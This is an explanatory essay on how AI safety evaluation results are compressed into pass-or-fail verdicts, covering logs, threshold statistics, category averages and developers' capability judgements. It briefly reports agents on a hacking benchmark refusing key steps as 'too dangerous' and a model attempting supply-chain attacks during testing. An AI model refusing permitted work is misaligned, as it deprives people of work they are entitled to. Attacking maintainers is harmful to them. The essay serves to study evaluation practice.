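# What is lost when AI safety evaluations are reduced to pass or fail

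## What a safety evaluation produces and how it becomes a pass or fail

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, or will do something harmful when asked. An evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, then records and scores its responses. The evaluator may be the company that built the model, an outside firm or a government institute. Some tests measure capability, such as whether the model can break into a computer network. Others measure conduct, for instance by sending the model several hundred requests it should refuse and counting how often it helps.

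Most people who act on the result of a safety evaluation never see the test. They see a percentage in a document or a sentence containing the word "passed". Some see even less because a program reads the result from a data field for them.

In a hypothetical evaluation, an evaluator sends a model 500 harmful requests with its safeguards on. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and other measures meant to stop a capable model from causing harm. The model gives 10 unsafe answers, a rate of 2%. The evaluator passes any model with a rate below 5%, so this one passes. Eight of the 10 unsafe answers are in one risk category of 100 requests, a rate of 8%. The model gives two unsafe answers to the other 400 requests, a rate of 0.5%. The evaluator then repeats the test with safeguards off, and the model gives 150 unsafe answers, a rate of 30%. A buyer who is told only that the model passed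 doesn't see any of these figures.

### What the evaluator holds at the end of a test

The raw output of an evaluation is a record of every exchange, called a transcript or log. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from researchers at the UK and US government AI institutes and several other groups, uses "log" for any record that comes from running an AI system. These records include the prompts, the model's replies and written reasoning, its calls to outside tools, what those tools return, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. Testing software now records most of this automatically. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, each log contains the input, output, target answer and score for each sample, along with the aggregate results, the model's name and the settings, according to Inspect's *Log Files*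 documentation.

These files can reach several gigabytes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts of agents, which are models that use tools and carry out a task over many steps. Many of the transcripts are dozens of pages long. The institute's researchers were looking partly for faults in the tests themselves, such as broken tools and unexpected refusals.

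Such faults can change what a score means. Dubois and colleagues measured cybersecurity skill with Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles in which an agent has to find a hidden string of text. They ran the set ten times and scored each of the 400 attempts as solved or unsolved. The scores were unexpectedly low, and when the researchers read some of the transcripts, they found agents that had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or had stopped halfway through. A search for words like "sorry" caught only a few of these cases, because models word their refusals in many ways, so the team built an AI grader that sorted attempts into four categories, from earnest effort to persistent refusal. An agent that lacks a skill and an agent that declines to use it both get "unsolved", but the difference matters for a safety decision because a cleverer prompt may overcome a refusal. Evaluators call the effort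 to bring out a model's full ability elicitation, and a low score is hard to interpret without knowing how much elicitation was done.

Elicitation is one of the test conditions, along with the model version, safeguards, tools, prompts and budget. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) shows fairly clearly why these conditions matter. Its metric is an "unsafe rate", the share of responses that trigger at least one safety item on a grading rubric, unless an exemption applies. The researchers ran 11 models with no filters and no system prompt (a company's standing instructions, placed before the user's message), in a fast mode without extended reasoning, to isolate what the models had learned in training. The rates therefore describe the models alone, and a buyer would need to be careful in applying them to a finished product with filters.

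The conditions of a test can change its result substantially. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, gives an example. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in seven languages across 16 policy areas and measured how often the response did not assist the harm. The rate was 94.67% through the programming interface with no system prompt, and 99.53% on Anthropic's consumer site with a system prompt. The failure rates were therefore 5.33% and 0.47%, about an elevenfold difference. Under the fictional 5% rule, the consumer version would pass and the programming interface version would narrowly fail, though its margin of error of 0.73 points extends below 5%. Neither figure includes the real-time monitoring that Anthropic adds in production.

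According to the same card, the model scored almost two points below Claude Opus 5 without a system prompt, and most of the gap came from requests about illegal substances. In one case the model declined to name an injection dose but then described in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades conservatively and counted such answers as failures, including many that discouraged drug use. Readers need the example to judge whether that grading is too strict.

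The last part is the evaluator's own judgement, which is often the hardest to turn into a number. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, wrote that it was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. How much a reader can rely on that judgement depends on the conditions under which METR worked and reported. METR had access through the programming interface and some information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire and a researcher interview. It dated its observations to September 23 and noted that it had tested an early snapshot. Anthropic did not pay for the work but could edit the text before METR approved it.

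### Who acts on the result

A recipient is any person or program that acts on an evaluation result without having run the evaluation. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on a draft guide, the US standards agency NIST names business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators as users of evaluation reports.

A buyer decides whether to license the model for a particular job, usually with other models available. An application builder, who puts the model inside a product, decides what further protections to add, and may be about to replace the system prompt under which the evaluator got the good result. A regulator decides whether the developer has met a legal duty and whether to ask for more evidence.

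An insurer would have to decide whether to cover harm the model causes, and at what price. The evidence that insurers already rely on evaluations is limited. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), a submission from a small organisation, lists underwriting among the growing uses of evaluation results but does not show how common this use is.

The remaining recipient is an automated deployment check, a program in a company's release process that reads a value and either releases the model or blocks it. A human buyer who finds a result puzzling can write to the developer, but the check can use only the fields it was given.

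### The chain of compression

The evaluator first reduces the transcripts to a summary rate, and has to choose which rate to calculate. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of ten governmental members, recommends in its guide *Best Practice* (2026) that evaluators match the metric to the purpose, using an average for typical performance and perhaps a worst case for assessing risk. In the fictional test, the average is 2% and the worst known category is 8%, so the same 500 answers would have produced a fail if the evaluator had applied the 5% rule to each category. The Network regards summary statistics as insufficient on their own and wants evaluators to keep full logs of both the model and any AI judge that graded it, with the model version, the exact version of the test code and all the settings. Inspect, by contrast, has a convenience option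 that loads a log's metadata and aggregate scores without the samples.

Next, somebody compares the rate with a threshold and announces a verdict. A result with only two possible values, such as pass or fail, is a flag. It omits how far the measurement was from the threshold and any doubt about the test. For example, Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 classified one result, on covert influence campaigns, as inconclusive, which a pass-or-fail flag cannot record. The score fell in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher level of risk, but the test appeared to have hit its ceiling and used simulated people as targets.

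The verdict then goes into a model card, a document that describes a model's uses, results and limits (a system card does this for a whole AI product). The developer may restore some of the lost detail by printing the rates and conditions beside the verdict. This can be brief. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports in one sentence that the rate of harmless responses was slightly below that of Opus 5, mainly on requests about illegal substances. That sentence omits the numbers but still shows readers where to look, whereas other developers could write only that the model met their safety standard.

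For software to use the result, someone has to turn it into structured data. One model is the in-toto project's specification for claims about how a piece of software was made, which the software's users can verify. The information in such a record depends on the format and on how much of it people fill in. The most reduced form is a certification mark, which a product may carry once someone has declared that it meets a standard.

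Here is the fictional result at each point, assuming the recipient has no other information and the developer writes a brief card.

| Form | What the recipient receives | What the recipient can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Raw findings | Both sets of 500 requests, answers and grades, with the test conditions | All the rates, and whether the grading was reasonable |
| Summary rate | "10 unsafe answers in 500 (2%)" | The average. A category of 100 requests could have any rate from 0% to 10% |
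| Verdict | "Pass: below 5% on 500 requests" | There were between 0 and 24 unsafe answers |
| Card | "The model met our threshold for harmful requests" | The developer had a test and a threshold. The size of each is unknown |
| Machine-readable field | `safety_evaluation: PASSED` | Someone recorded a pass on some safety test |
| Mark | A badge on the product page | The product qualified under a scheme, whose rules the recipient would have to look up |

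The 30% result with safeguards off is missing from the second row onward, and no later step could recover it because the summary rate describes only the first run.

### Who makes the statement

The word "passed" also means different things depending on who wrote it. Other industries distinguish these meanings with the vocabulary in an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020). The standard defines attestation as issuing a statement that something has demonstrably met specified requirements. An attestation by the product's supplier is called a declaration, or "self-attestation" in everyday language. It is called certification when the issuer is independent of the supplier and has no interest in the product as a user. A purchaser or regulator may also assess a product on its own account, but the standard has no special term for the resulting statement.

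An audit is the process of gathering information and judging objectively to what extent the requirements are met. It can therefore end in a long report of partial findings, while an attestation states that the requirements have been fulfilled. Hiring an outsider does not always make the activity independent, because ISO/IEC still count it as the supplier's own if a consultant works on behalf of the supplier and under its control.

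In the fictional case, a developer that runs the 500 requests and publishes "PASSED" has made a declaration. If an independent laboratory assesses the model against a published requirement and issues the statement itself, that is certification. The field in the table looks the same in both cases unless it also names the issuer and the requirement. METR's work on Mythos 5.2 fits neither term well, because METR is separate from Anthropic but gave an opinion about capability and did not attest that the model had met any requirement.

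### Which losses matter

Some compression is unavoidable. A procurement office cannot read gigabytes of transcripts for every model, and a deployment check needs a value to compare with a rule. Developers also have a decent reason to withhold some raw findings, because an unsafe answer to a request about weapons may be dangerous to publish. If the test was sound, a pass is also useful information, because no model that scored on the wrong side of the threshold receives one.

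A lost detail matters if a recipient would have decided differently with it, which varies by recipient, so it seems wrong to count every missing detail as a defect. Suppose three companies are considering the fictional model. One wants it to sort invoices, with the safeguards on and no contact with the public. It would probably buy the model at 2% or at 8%, so it loses little by seeing only the flag. Another is building a public service in the category where eight of the ten unsafe answers fell. If it knew of the 8%, it might add its own filter or choose a different model. The third plans to run the model with its safeguards off, so the relevant figure is 30%. A deployment check that reads only `PASSED` would let all three go ahead.

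## How much information a threshold discards

In the fictional example, having only the flag does little harm to the invoice company but could do a lot of harm to the other two. In the early 1950s, the mathematician David Blackwell worked out how to compare two sources of information by what people can do with them, and his method applies to a rate and a flag computed from it.

### When a flag serves as well as the rate

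In Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), an experiment is any procedure whose outcome depends partly on chance and partly on a fact the observer doesn't know. A safety test reported as a rate is one experiment, and the same test reported as pass or fail is another. The rate is "more informative" if, in every decision problem, a person who sees the rate can match any expected loss that a person who sees only the pass-or-fail result can achieve.

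The rate meets this definition because anyone who has it can compare it with 5% and produce the flag. Statisticians call the flag a garbling of the rate. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) sets out the argument that a recipient with the rate can do anything they would have done on seeing "pass" or "fail", by working out the flag and ignoring everything else. Having the rate instead of the flag therefore can't leave anyone worse off, provided they use it sensibly.

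The converse took longer to prove. If one source serves at least as well as another in every possible decision, the weaker source must be a garbling of the stronger. Blackwell proved this in 1951, but only for an unknown fact with two possible values. His 1953 paper, *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed a restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states the full result: every decision-maker who reasons by probabilities "weakly prefers" the ungarbled source, whatever their prior beliefs and losses. "Weakly" allows for ties, and a flag is good enough for exactly those recipients who would do as well with it as with the ungarbled source.

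To find them, let x be the rate and u(a, x) the recipient's expected gain from action a when the rate is x. A recipient with the rate can choose the best action at each value of x. A recipient with the flag has to choose one action for all passing models and one for all failing models. The average gains are:

- with the rate: E[ maxₐ u(a, x) ]
- with the flag: E[ maxₐ E( u(a, x) | flag ) ]

The top line is never smaller, because choosing separately at each value can't do worse than making one choice for all of them. The flag loses nothing when the two lines are equal, which happens only if one action is best, or tied for best, at every passing value that could occur, and one action, possibly a different one, is best or tied for best at every failing value that could occur.

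Suppose a developer offers a company a model whose unsafe-answer rate is equally likely to be 0.2%, 2% or 4.5%. All three rates would pass a 5% threshold. Each request brings the company a benefit of 1, and each unsafe answer causes it a loss of c. The average gain per request is 1 − c × rate, so the company should deploy the model if the rate is below 1/c.

If an unsafe answer costs 10, the break-even rate is 10%. The company deploys in all three cases, so it loses nothing by seeing only the flag. If an unsafe answer costs 100, the break-even rate is 1%. With only the flag, the company expects an average unsafe rate of 2.23%. Deploying would lose it an average of 1.23 per request, so it doesn't deploy and gains 0. A company that sees the rate deploys only the 0.2% model, which gains it 0.8 per request. It gets that model one time in three, so its average gain is 0.27 per request.

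| Cost of an unsafe answer | Average gain with the flag | Average gain with the rate | Loss from having only the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| 45 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The loss is largest at a cost of about 45, where a company that sees only the flag is nearly indifferent between deploying and not deploying. There is no loss below about 22, where the company would deploy any of the three models, or at 500 and above, where it would gain nothing by deploying any of them.

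A flag set at 1% would have served the company with a cost of 100 as well as the rate does, but the evaluator chose 5%, which is the break-even rate for somebody whose unsafe answers cost 20. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a paper from a security vendor's laboratory, similarly derives the evidence a recipient needs from how much worse it is to deploy an unsafe model than to delay unnecessarily. A regulator who considers it 100 times worse, and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe, needs a result that shifts the odds by a factor of 100. Distinguishing a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5% then takes 915 prompts without a single harmful answer, and distinguishing 0.1% from 0.05% takes 9,204. Two regulators who weigh these errors differently could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same clean result, but only if they know how many prompts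 the evaluator used.

How much the company loses by seeing only the pass/fail flag also depends on its options, and many buyers can choose among several models. If this company could pick any one of the three, it would lose something even when the loss from an unsafe answer is only 10. All three models pass, so it would have to choose blindly, for an average gain of 0.78 instead of the 0.98 the best model would bring.

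Blackwell's ordering takes the model and the test as given, so it doesn't settle the economic arguments for coarse grades, which depend on how developers respond to the grades. It also leaves many pairs of sources unranked, such as the overall rate of 2% and a flag for the worst category, because nobody could compute either from the other. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* makes the general point that the amount of information isn't all that matters. The company building a public service in the weak category would probably do better with the flag than with the overall rate, even though the flag has only two values.

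### The cost of a cut in lost data

The deployer example measures the loss for one decision at a time. Statisticians developed a more general measure for dichotomisation, which means splitting a graduated measurement into two classes. It expresses the loss as the share of the data that the split in effect throws away.

Take a normally distributed measurement with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean. The analyst records only whether each value falls below a cut, c standard deviations from the mean. The probability of falling below is Φ(c), the area under the bell curve to the left of the cut. A small shift in the mean changes this probability in proportion to φ(c), the height of the curve at the cut. The variance of a yes-or-no record is Φ(c)(1 − Φ(c)). Dividing the squared sensitivity by the variance gives the information in each record, as a fraction of the information in the full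 measurement:

efficiency = φ(c)² / [Φ(c)(1 − Φ(c))]

When scores are normally distributed with a known standard deviation, reducing them to pass or fail at the median keeps 2/π, or 64%, of their information about the mean. The share falls to 44% when the threshold is one standard deviation from the median and to about 13% at two, where an analyst would need more than seven times as many records to estimate the mean as precisely.

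*The Cost of Dichotomization* (Cohen, 1983) derives the same expression from how much a cut weakens the correlation between two variables. In one of Cohen's examples, a study of 80 people has a 78% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30. Splitting one variable at its mean lowers that chance to 57%, as if the researcher had discarded 30 of the 80 people. Cohen assumed normally distributed data and thought the surviving share might be 1% to 15% higher in practice.

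Safety thresholds are often far from the middle of the likely results, because developers hope to pass comfortably. In the fictional test, a model with a true rate of 3.3% would give 16.5 unsafe answers on average, with a standard deviation of 4. The line between 24 and 25 unsafe answers is then two standard deviations away, so the flag carries roughly 13% as much information about the rate as the count does. For a model with a true rate of 2%, the share is close to zero because it passes almost every time. A pass rules out a very unsafe model but barely helps distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 2%.

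Adding even a few classes beyond pass and fail would preserve more information. *Categorisation of continuous risk factors in epidemiological publications* notes that statistical efficiency rises with the number of groups. For a normally distributed measurement, the best three-way split keeps 81% of the information and the best four-way split keeps 88%.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that researchers underestimate the loss. Erik (2026), in *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information*, summarises a study of 21,435 clinical trials, co-written with the statisticians Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell. The two-thirds of trials with a yes-or-no outcome were larger on average, but had larger standard errors and fewer statistically significant results. Some outcomes are inherently binary, so some of that loss was unavoidable. Doctors often defend cut-offs by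 saying that they have to make yes-or-no decisions anyway. One reader of Erik's post replied that a track coach also has to select a runner or not, but still records times rather than just marking runners "fast" or "slow".

*Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* (Bourigault and Bourigault, 2026) considers an operator who is choosing a rule for which language model answers each request and wants evidence that at least 99% of requests will stay within a budget. The full log records which model answered each request and whether the request went over budget. A compressed log omits the model for requests that went over. In the family of problems the paper analyses, using the compressed log multiplies the amount of data needed by a factor of order p/(1 − p), where p is the target proportion. For a 99% target, p/(1 − p) is 99. Keeping a count of how often the system used each model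 removes this increase without any new testing.

Most safety rates already depend on a cutoff applied to each response, before anyone compares the rate with a threshold. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested seven frontier models on 500 prompts about risks to children. A panel of three AI judges scored each response from 1 to 5, and the software then reduced the score to acceptable or unacceptable. By design, the failure rates, which ranged from 2% to 58%, measure how often a model fails but not how badly.

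The position of that inner cut can matter more than the 5% line. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, graded the same responses from 13 open-source models with the scoring methods of five benchmarks. On one set of prompts, 97% of responses were graded unsafe by a scorer that counts almost any answer as unsafe, and about 12% by one that requires specific harmful details. A recipient who knows the threshold but not the scorer can't tell how demanding the test was.

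### Results close to the threshold

The deployer example treated the rates as known. In practice an evaluator has an estimate from a limited number of requests, and a model near the threshold can land on either side by luck. These are the chances of passing the fictional test, which requires fewer than 25 unsafe answers in 500, if the requests are independent:

| True unsafe-answer rate | Chance of passing |
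|---|---|
| 3% | 99% |
| 4% | 85% |
| 5% | 47% |
| 6% | 15% |
| 7% | 3% |

A model with a true unsafe-answer rate of 6% has about a one in seven chance of passing a 500-request test that requires a rate below 5%. If the test also allowed a rate of exactly 5%, or 25 unsafe answers, the chance would rise to one in five. With 2,000 requests and the original rule, it would fall to about 2.5%. None of this is visible in the pass or fail result. A developer who can rerun the test until the model passes has an even higher chance of getting a pass.

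A confidence interval shows how far luck could have moved a result. For pass-or-fail data, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that two methods, the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals, performed best on simulated data. The 95% Wilson interval for an observed rate p̂ in n requests, with z = 1.96, is:

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Applied to the fictional results, it gives:

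| Result | Unsafe answers | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests, safeguards on | 10 of 500 | 2% | 1.1% to 3.6% |
| Worst category | 8 of 100 | 8% | 4.1% to 15.0% |
| All other requests | 2 of 400 | 0.5% | 0.1% to 1.8% |
| All requests, safeguards off | 150 of 500 | 30% | 26% to 34% |

The overall pass looks sound because the whole interval lies below 5%. The result for the worst category is less clear, because its observed rate is above the threshold but its interval extends below it. A category with a true rate of exactly 5% would produce eight or more unsafe answers about 13% of the time. A cautious recipient might ask for that category to be tested with more requests before deciding.

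The Clopper–Pearson interval is more conservative and guarantees at least the stated confidence. It gives 1.0% to 3.6% overall and 3.5% to 15.2% for the worst category. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies this method to language models and warns that, when harmful answers are rare, its lower bound is often zero unless the sample is very large.

The number of trials needed depends heavily on how close the model's failure rate is to the threshold. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on control policies trained by trial and error, calculates that about 45 trials without a failure are enough to certify a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. The same arithmetic gives about 875 trials if 4% of them fail, and about 3,300 if 4.5% do. An evaluator with a fixed budget will therefore sometimes have to report an inconclusive result.

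These calculations probably understate the uncertainty, because test requests are seldom independent. Evaluators often write many variants of one template, and a model that fails on one variant is more likely to fail on the next. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of requests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of requests in each family and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the 500 requests give about as much information as 263 independent ones. The chance that a model with a 6% failure rate passes then rises from 15% to roughly 23%.

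Pooling repeated runs of a test can also misstate how uncertain its score is. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) cites a finding from coding tests that the pooled interval is about twice as wide as it should be for the problems in the test and about half as wide as it should be for new problems. The second error matters more to a deployer, whose users will mostly send new requests.

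Kaur gives an older example, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts, for an interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. The evaluators had sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card didn't give the number of harmful responses. A reader can therefore estimate what share of prompts lead to a harmful response, but not how often a user would receive one.

The label on each prompt can also change from run to run. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, under 20 configurations and treated the majority label for each prompt as correct. A single run agreed with the majority label 92.5% of the time. The 7.5% disagreement is larger than the 5% allowance in the fictional rule. However, some of the errors would cancel out, and a model that refuses nearly everything would probably be more consistent.

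A harm rate far below the threshold can still matter at scale. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that harmful outputs can be rare enough for a model to look safe in testing and still occur when it handles the volume of requests in a real deployment. Over a million requests like those in the test, even the best model in the deployer example would give about 2,000 unsafe answers, and the 4.5% model would give 45,000. For much rarer harms, a test that finds no harmful answers is weak evidence of safety. Kaur calculates that a model with a harm rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers to 520 prompts, and at 0.01% the chance is 95%.

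### Averages over risk categories

An overall rate is an average of the category rates, weighted by each category's share of the test. In the fictional example, 0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 2%. If a test has k categories of equal size and the model is perfect in all but one, the rate in that category can reach k times the threshold before the overall rate reaches the threshold. With a 5% threshold, that is 25% for five categories and 60% for twelve, the number in CAREBench. With more than 20 categories, a model could answer every request in one of them unsafely and still pass.

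The evaluator chooses these weights, and a deployer's traffic may be quite different. If half of a service's requests fell in the weak category, its expected rate would be 4.25%, and if more than 60% did, the rate would exceed 5%. A deployer needs the category rates to calculate this. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the test prompts may still resemble what attackers send.

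Published results suggest that averages often hide weak spots. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) compared each model's overall score in multi-turn conversations with its average on the two risk mechanisms it handled worst. Across 13 models the median gap was 0.73 points, and one model scored 0.61 overall but −0.85 on its two weakest mechanisms. Some gap is expected, because the average of the two lowest scores can't be higher than the average of all the scores. *SHARP* (2026) avoids part of this problem by comparing models with each other, and found that models with similar average risk had very different worst-case results.

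Random variation can also make a category look bad, but it is unlikely to explain the concentration in the fictional example. If the ten unsafe answers had fallen at random among the 500 requests, the chance of eight or more landing in a given category of 100 would be below one in 10,000. The evaluator can therefore be confident that the category is worse than the rest, but not sure whether its true rate is above 5%.

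Giving every category its own flag would be the wrong way to fix the problem, though. Suppose an evaluator divides 500 requests into twelve categories of about 42 and fails any model that reaches 5% in one of them, which takes only three unsafe answers. A model with a true rate of 2% in every category would fail at least one of them nearly half the time. Publishing the twelve counts and the number of requests behind each takes little more space than publishing flags, and lets a recipient see which failures rest on three answers.

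Like the overall unsafe rate, category rates don't measure severity. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, illegal activities had the lowest average unsafe rate of seven categories under adversarial questions, at 18.27%, but the highest rate of violations that gave highly actionable help, at 13.28%. A buyer who ranked the categories by unsafe rate would have worried least about illegal activities.

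Results for the same category are not always comparable between tests either. Khan and Hadfield-Menell checked whether different benchmarks ranked the 13 models in the same order within a category. The average rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.84 for fraud and deception but only 0.29 for privacy. A buyer comparing two vendors' privacy results would need to know that both came from the same benchmark.

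## How developers turn test results into threshold verdicts

The 5% rule in the fictional test is a number, so anyone with the count of unsafe answers can check the verdict. Thresholds for dangerous capabilities are usually described in words, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. Developers set them out in safety frameworks, their policies for managing catastrophic risks. To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, a developer runs several tests, compares each result with the bar for that test, consults experts and then makes a judgement.

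### How Anthropic reached one biology verdict

Anthropic's framework has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons that already exist and could cause catastrophic damage. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. In September 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Mythos 5.1 does not cross CB-2.

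Part of the evidence came from automated tests. Each has a bar above which Anthropic considers the result notable.

| Test | Threshold | Bar | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long tasks on acquiring a virus | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | Experts' average, 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades suppliers' screening | CB-1 | All five criteria for all ten pathogens, by at least one method | All five criteria for one pathogen |
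| Modelling and designing RNA sequences | CB-2 | 75th percentile of 57 human participants, with a second bar at the best participant | Above the first bar |
| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | CB-2 | Score of a standard protein model | Above the bar |

Mythos 5.1 met a benchmark on both tests relevant to CB-2. On the RNA test, it predicted sequences better than the best human participant in one of eight runs. Anthropic's verdict was still "not crossed" because it holds that a model can pass these tests and may still be unable to do the rest of the work, although a model that failed them would probably lack the capability.

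The decision therefore depended mostly on expert judgment. Experts in biology and chemistry developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insights of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0. With disagreement that wide, a few more reviewers could have changed the overall results considerably. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4, the rating closest to the definition of CB-2.

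One exercise produced evidence to the contrary. Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. The teams with a plant pathologist scored slightly higher than the teams of generalists, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agrees with the organisers that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. The language models seem to have partly substituted for experts, although a plant pathologist is much easier to recruit than one of the specialists CB-2 refers to.

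Anthropic based its verdict on weaknesses that the human testers found. The model rarely produced new ideas, and it accepted whatever framing the user supplied. It sometimes misreported the conclusions of scientific papers, and its laboratory plans could ignore the user's stated limits on space and staff.

A recipient who reads only that Mythos 5.1 "does not cross the CB-2 threshold" gets none of these results. The sentence also omits some facts about the verdict itself:

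- The human testers generally used an earlier version with its safeguards removed. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses are more pronounced in that version, which modestly reduces its confidence in the assessment.
- Anthropic restricted access to the model's biology capabilities more tightly than it does for weaker models, even though the verdict was negative.
- The previous verdict was already difficult. In June, Anthropic called its negative CB-2 verdict on Claude Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Mythos 5.1 is modestly more capable.
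- The threshold can change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a new version of the novel-weapons threshold among the changes since the report before it. Two verdicts of "not crossed" may therefore refer to different lines.

### When tests cannot rule a capability out

Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities, but it hasn't established that the model has them. It finds it hard to be sure whether any model passes that threshold, so it assumes that its stronger models do and applies the matching protections. Recording this as `CB-1: YES` would suggest that Anthropic had demonstrated the danger, when it had only been unable to rule it out.

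A developer can rule a capability out if a model that had it would almost certainly have done better on the tests. If models with and without the capability could both have produced the same results, the question stays open. As an invented example of how a test moves from one situation to the other, suppose an evaluator starts from even odds that a model is over the threshold, and that 95% of models over the threshold would reach a certain score on the test.

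| Share of models below the threshold that also clear the bar | Chance of the capability if the model fails the test | Chance of the capability if it clears the bar |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 83% |
| 80% | 20% | 54% |

As models improve, harmless ones also start to score above a test's threshold, so a score above it provides little evidence that a model is dangerous. Researchers call such a test saturated. Anthropic has become less confident in its low estimate of the risk from automated AI research, partly because its most concrete tests have saturated.

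Outside evaluators have the same difficulty. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities. The model completed some tasks that every public model METR had tried had failed, and METR couldn't establish an upper bound. METR still believed that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The model had sometimes misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it had focused on the wrong measures of success. In the summary of its June card, Anthropic wrote that METR's testing "was consistent with" Anthropic's own conclusion about AI research. That is accurate, but results that set no upper bound would also be consistent with a more capable model.

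A positive verdict can be just as hard to interpret. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gives more detail. On challenges involving real software and hardware, the model solved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top "Elite" class. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14% and 17% in each of the lower three classes. A network defender could use this breakdown to judge which attacks had become more likely, though the higher score on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests that the difficulty labels are rough.

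Anthropic's February 2026 framework shifts some emphasis from yes-or-no thresholds, which rule capabilities in or out, to an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a set of notes on the company's card for Claude Mythos Preview. This approach probably suits ambiguous evidence better. It also makes the developer's reasoning more important, because readers have fewer fixed thresholds to check.

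### Whether the results support the verdict

The best-known criticism of these verdicts is that companies publish results and conclusions without connecting them. In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) reviewed reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and found that they mostly didn't explain why strong-looking results indicated safety.

OpenAI's report on its o3 model included results from four biology tests. OpenAI considered one of them nearly saturated, and on the others o3 matched or substantially beat human experts. The company concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but didn't explain which result would have shown that they had crossed that threshold. Google DeepMind supported its verdict on Gemini 2.5 Pro with six multiple-choice tests, but gave no human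 scores for comparison. Anthropic published thresholds for many of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4, but mostly without explaining what they meant or which tests had determined its verdict. It also repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was weaker than Claude Opus 4, which doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was safe. Stein-Perlman accepted that Google DeepMind's cybersecurity scores were low enough to suggest safety, but objected that the company hadn't stated its thresholds.

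Readers of the post raised two main objections. One reader found the argument circular, because somebody has to decide what counts as a good evaluation. This objection seems fairly weak, since a company can explain why it considers a score of 70% safe even if nobody agrees on a universal standard. Another reader defended very high bars, arguing that current tests don't require the long memory and continuous learning that real work does. That may well be right, but it is the kind of reason Stein-Perlman wanted companies to give, and the same reader thought Anthropic should have been more open about its reasoning.

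Anthropic's practice has since improved. The Mythos 5.1 card gives a bar for every automated test and human scores for some, and it lists the weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying. It doesn't specify how much those weaknesses would have to shrink for the verdict to change.

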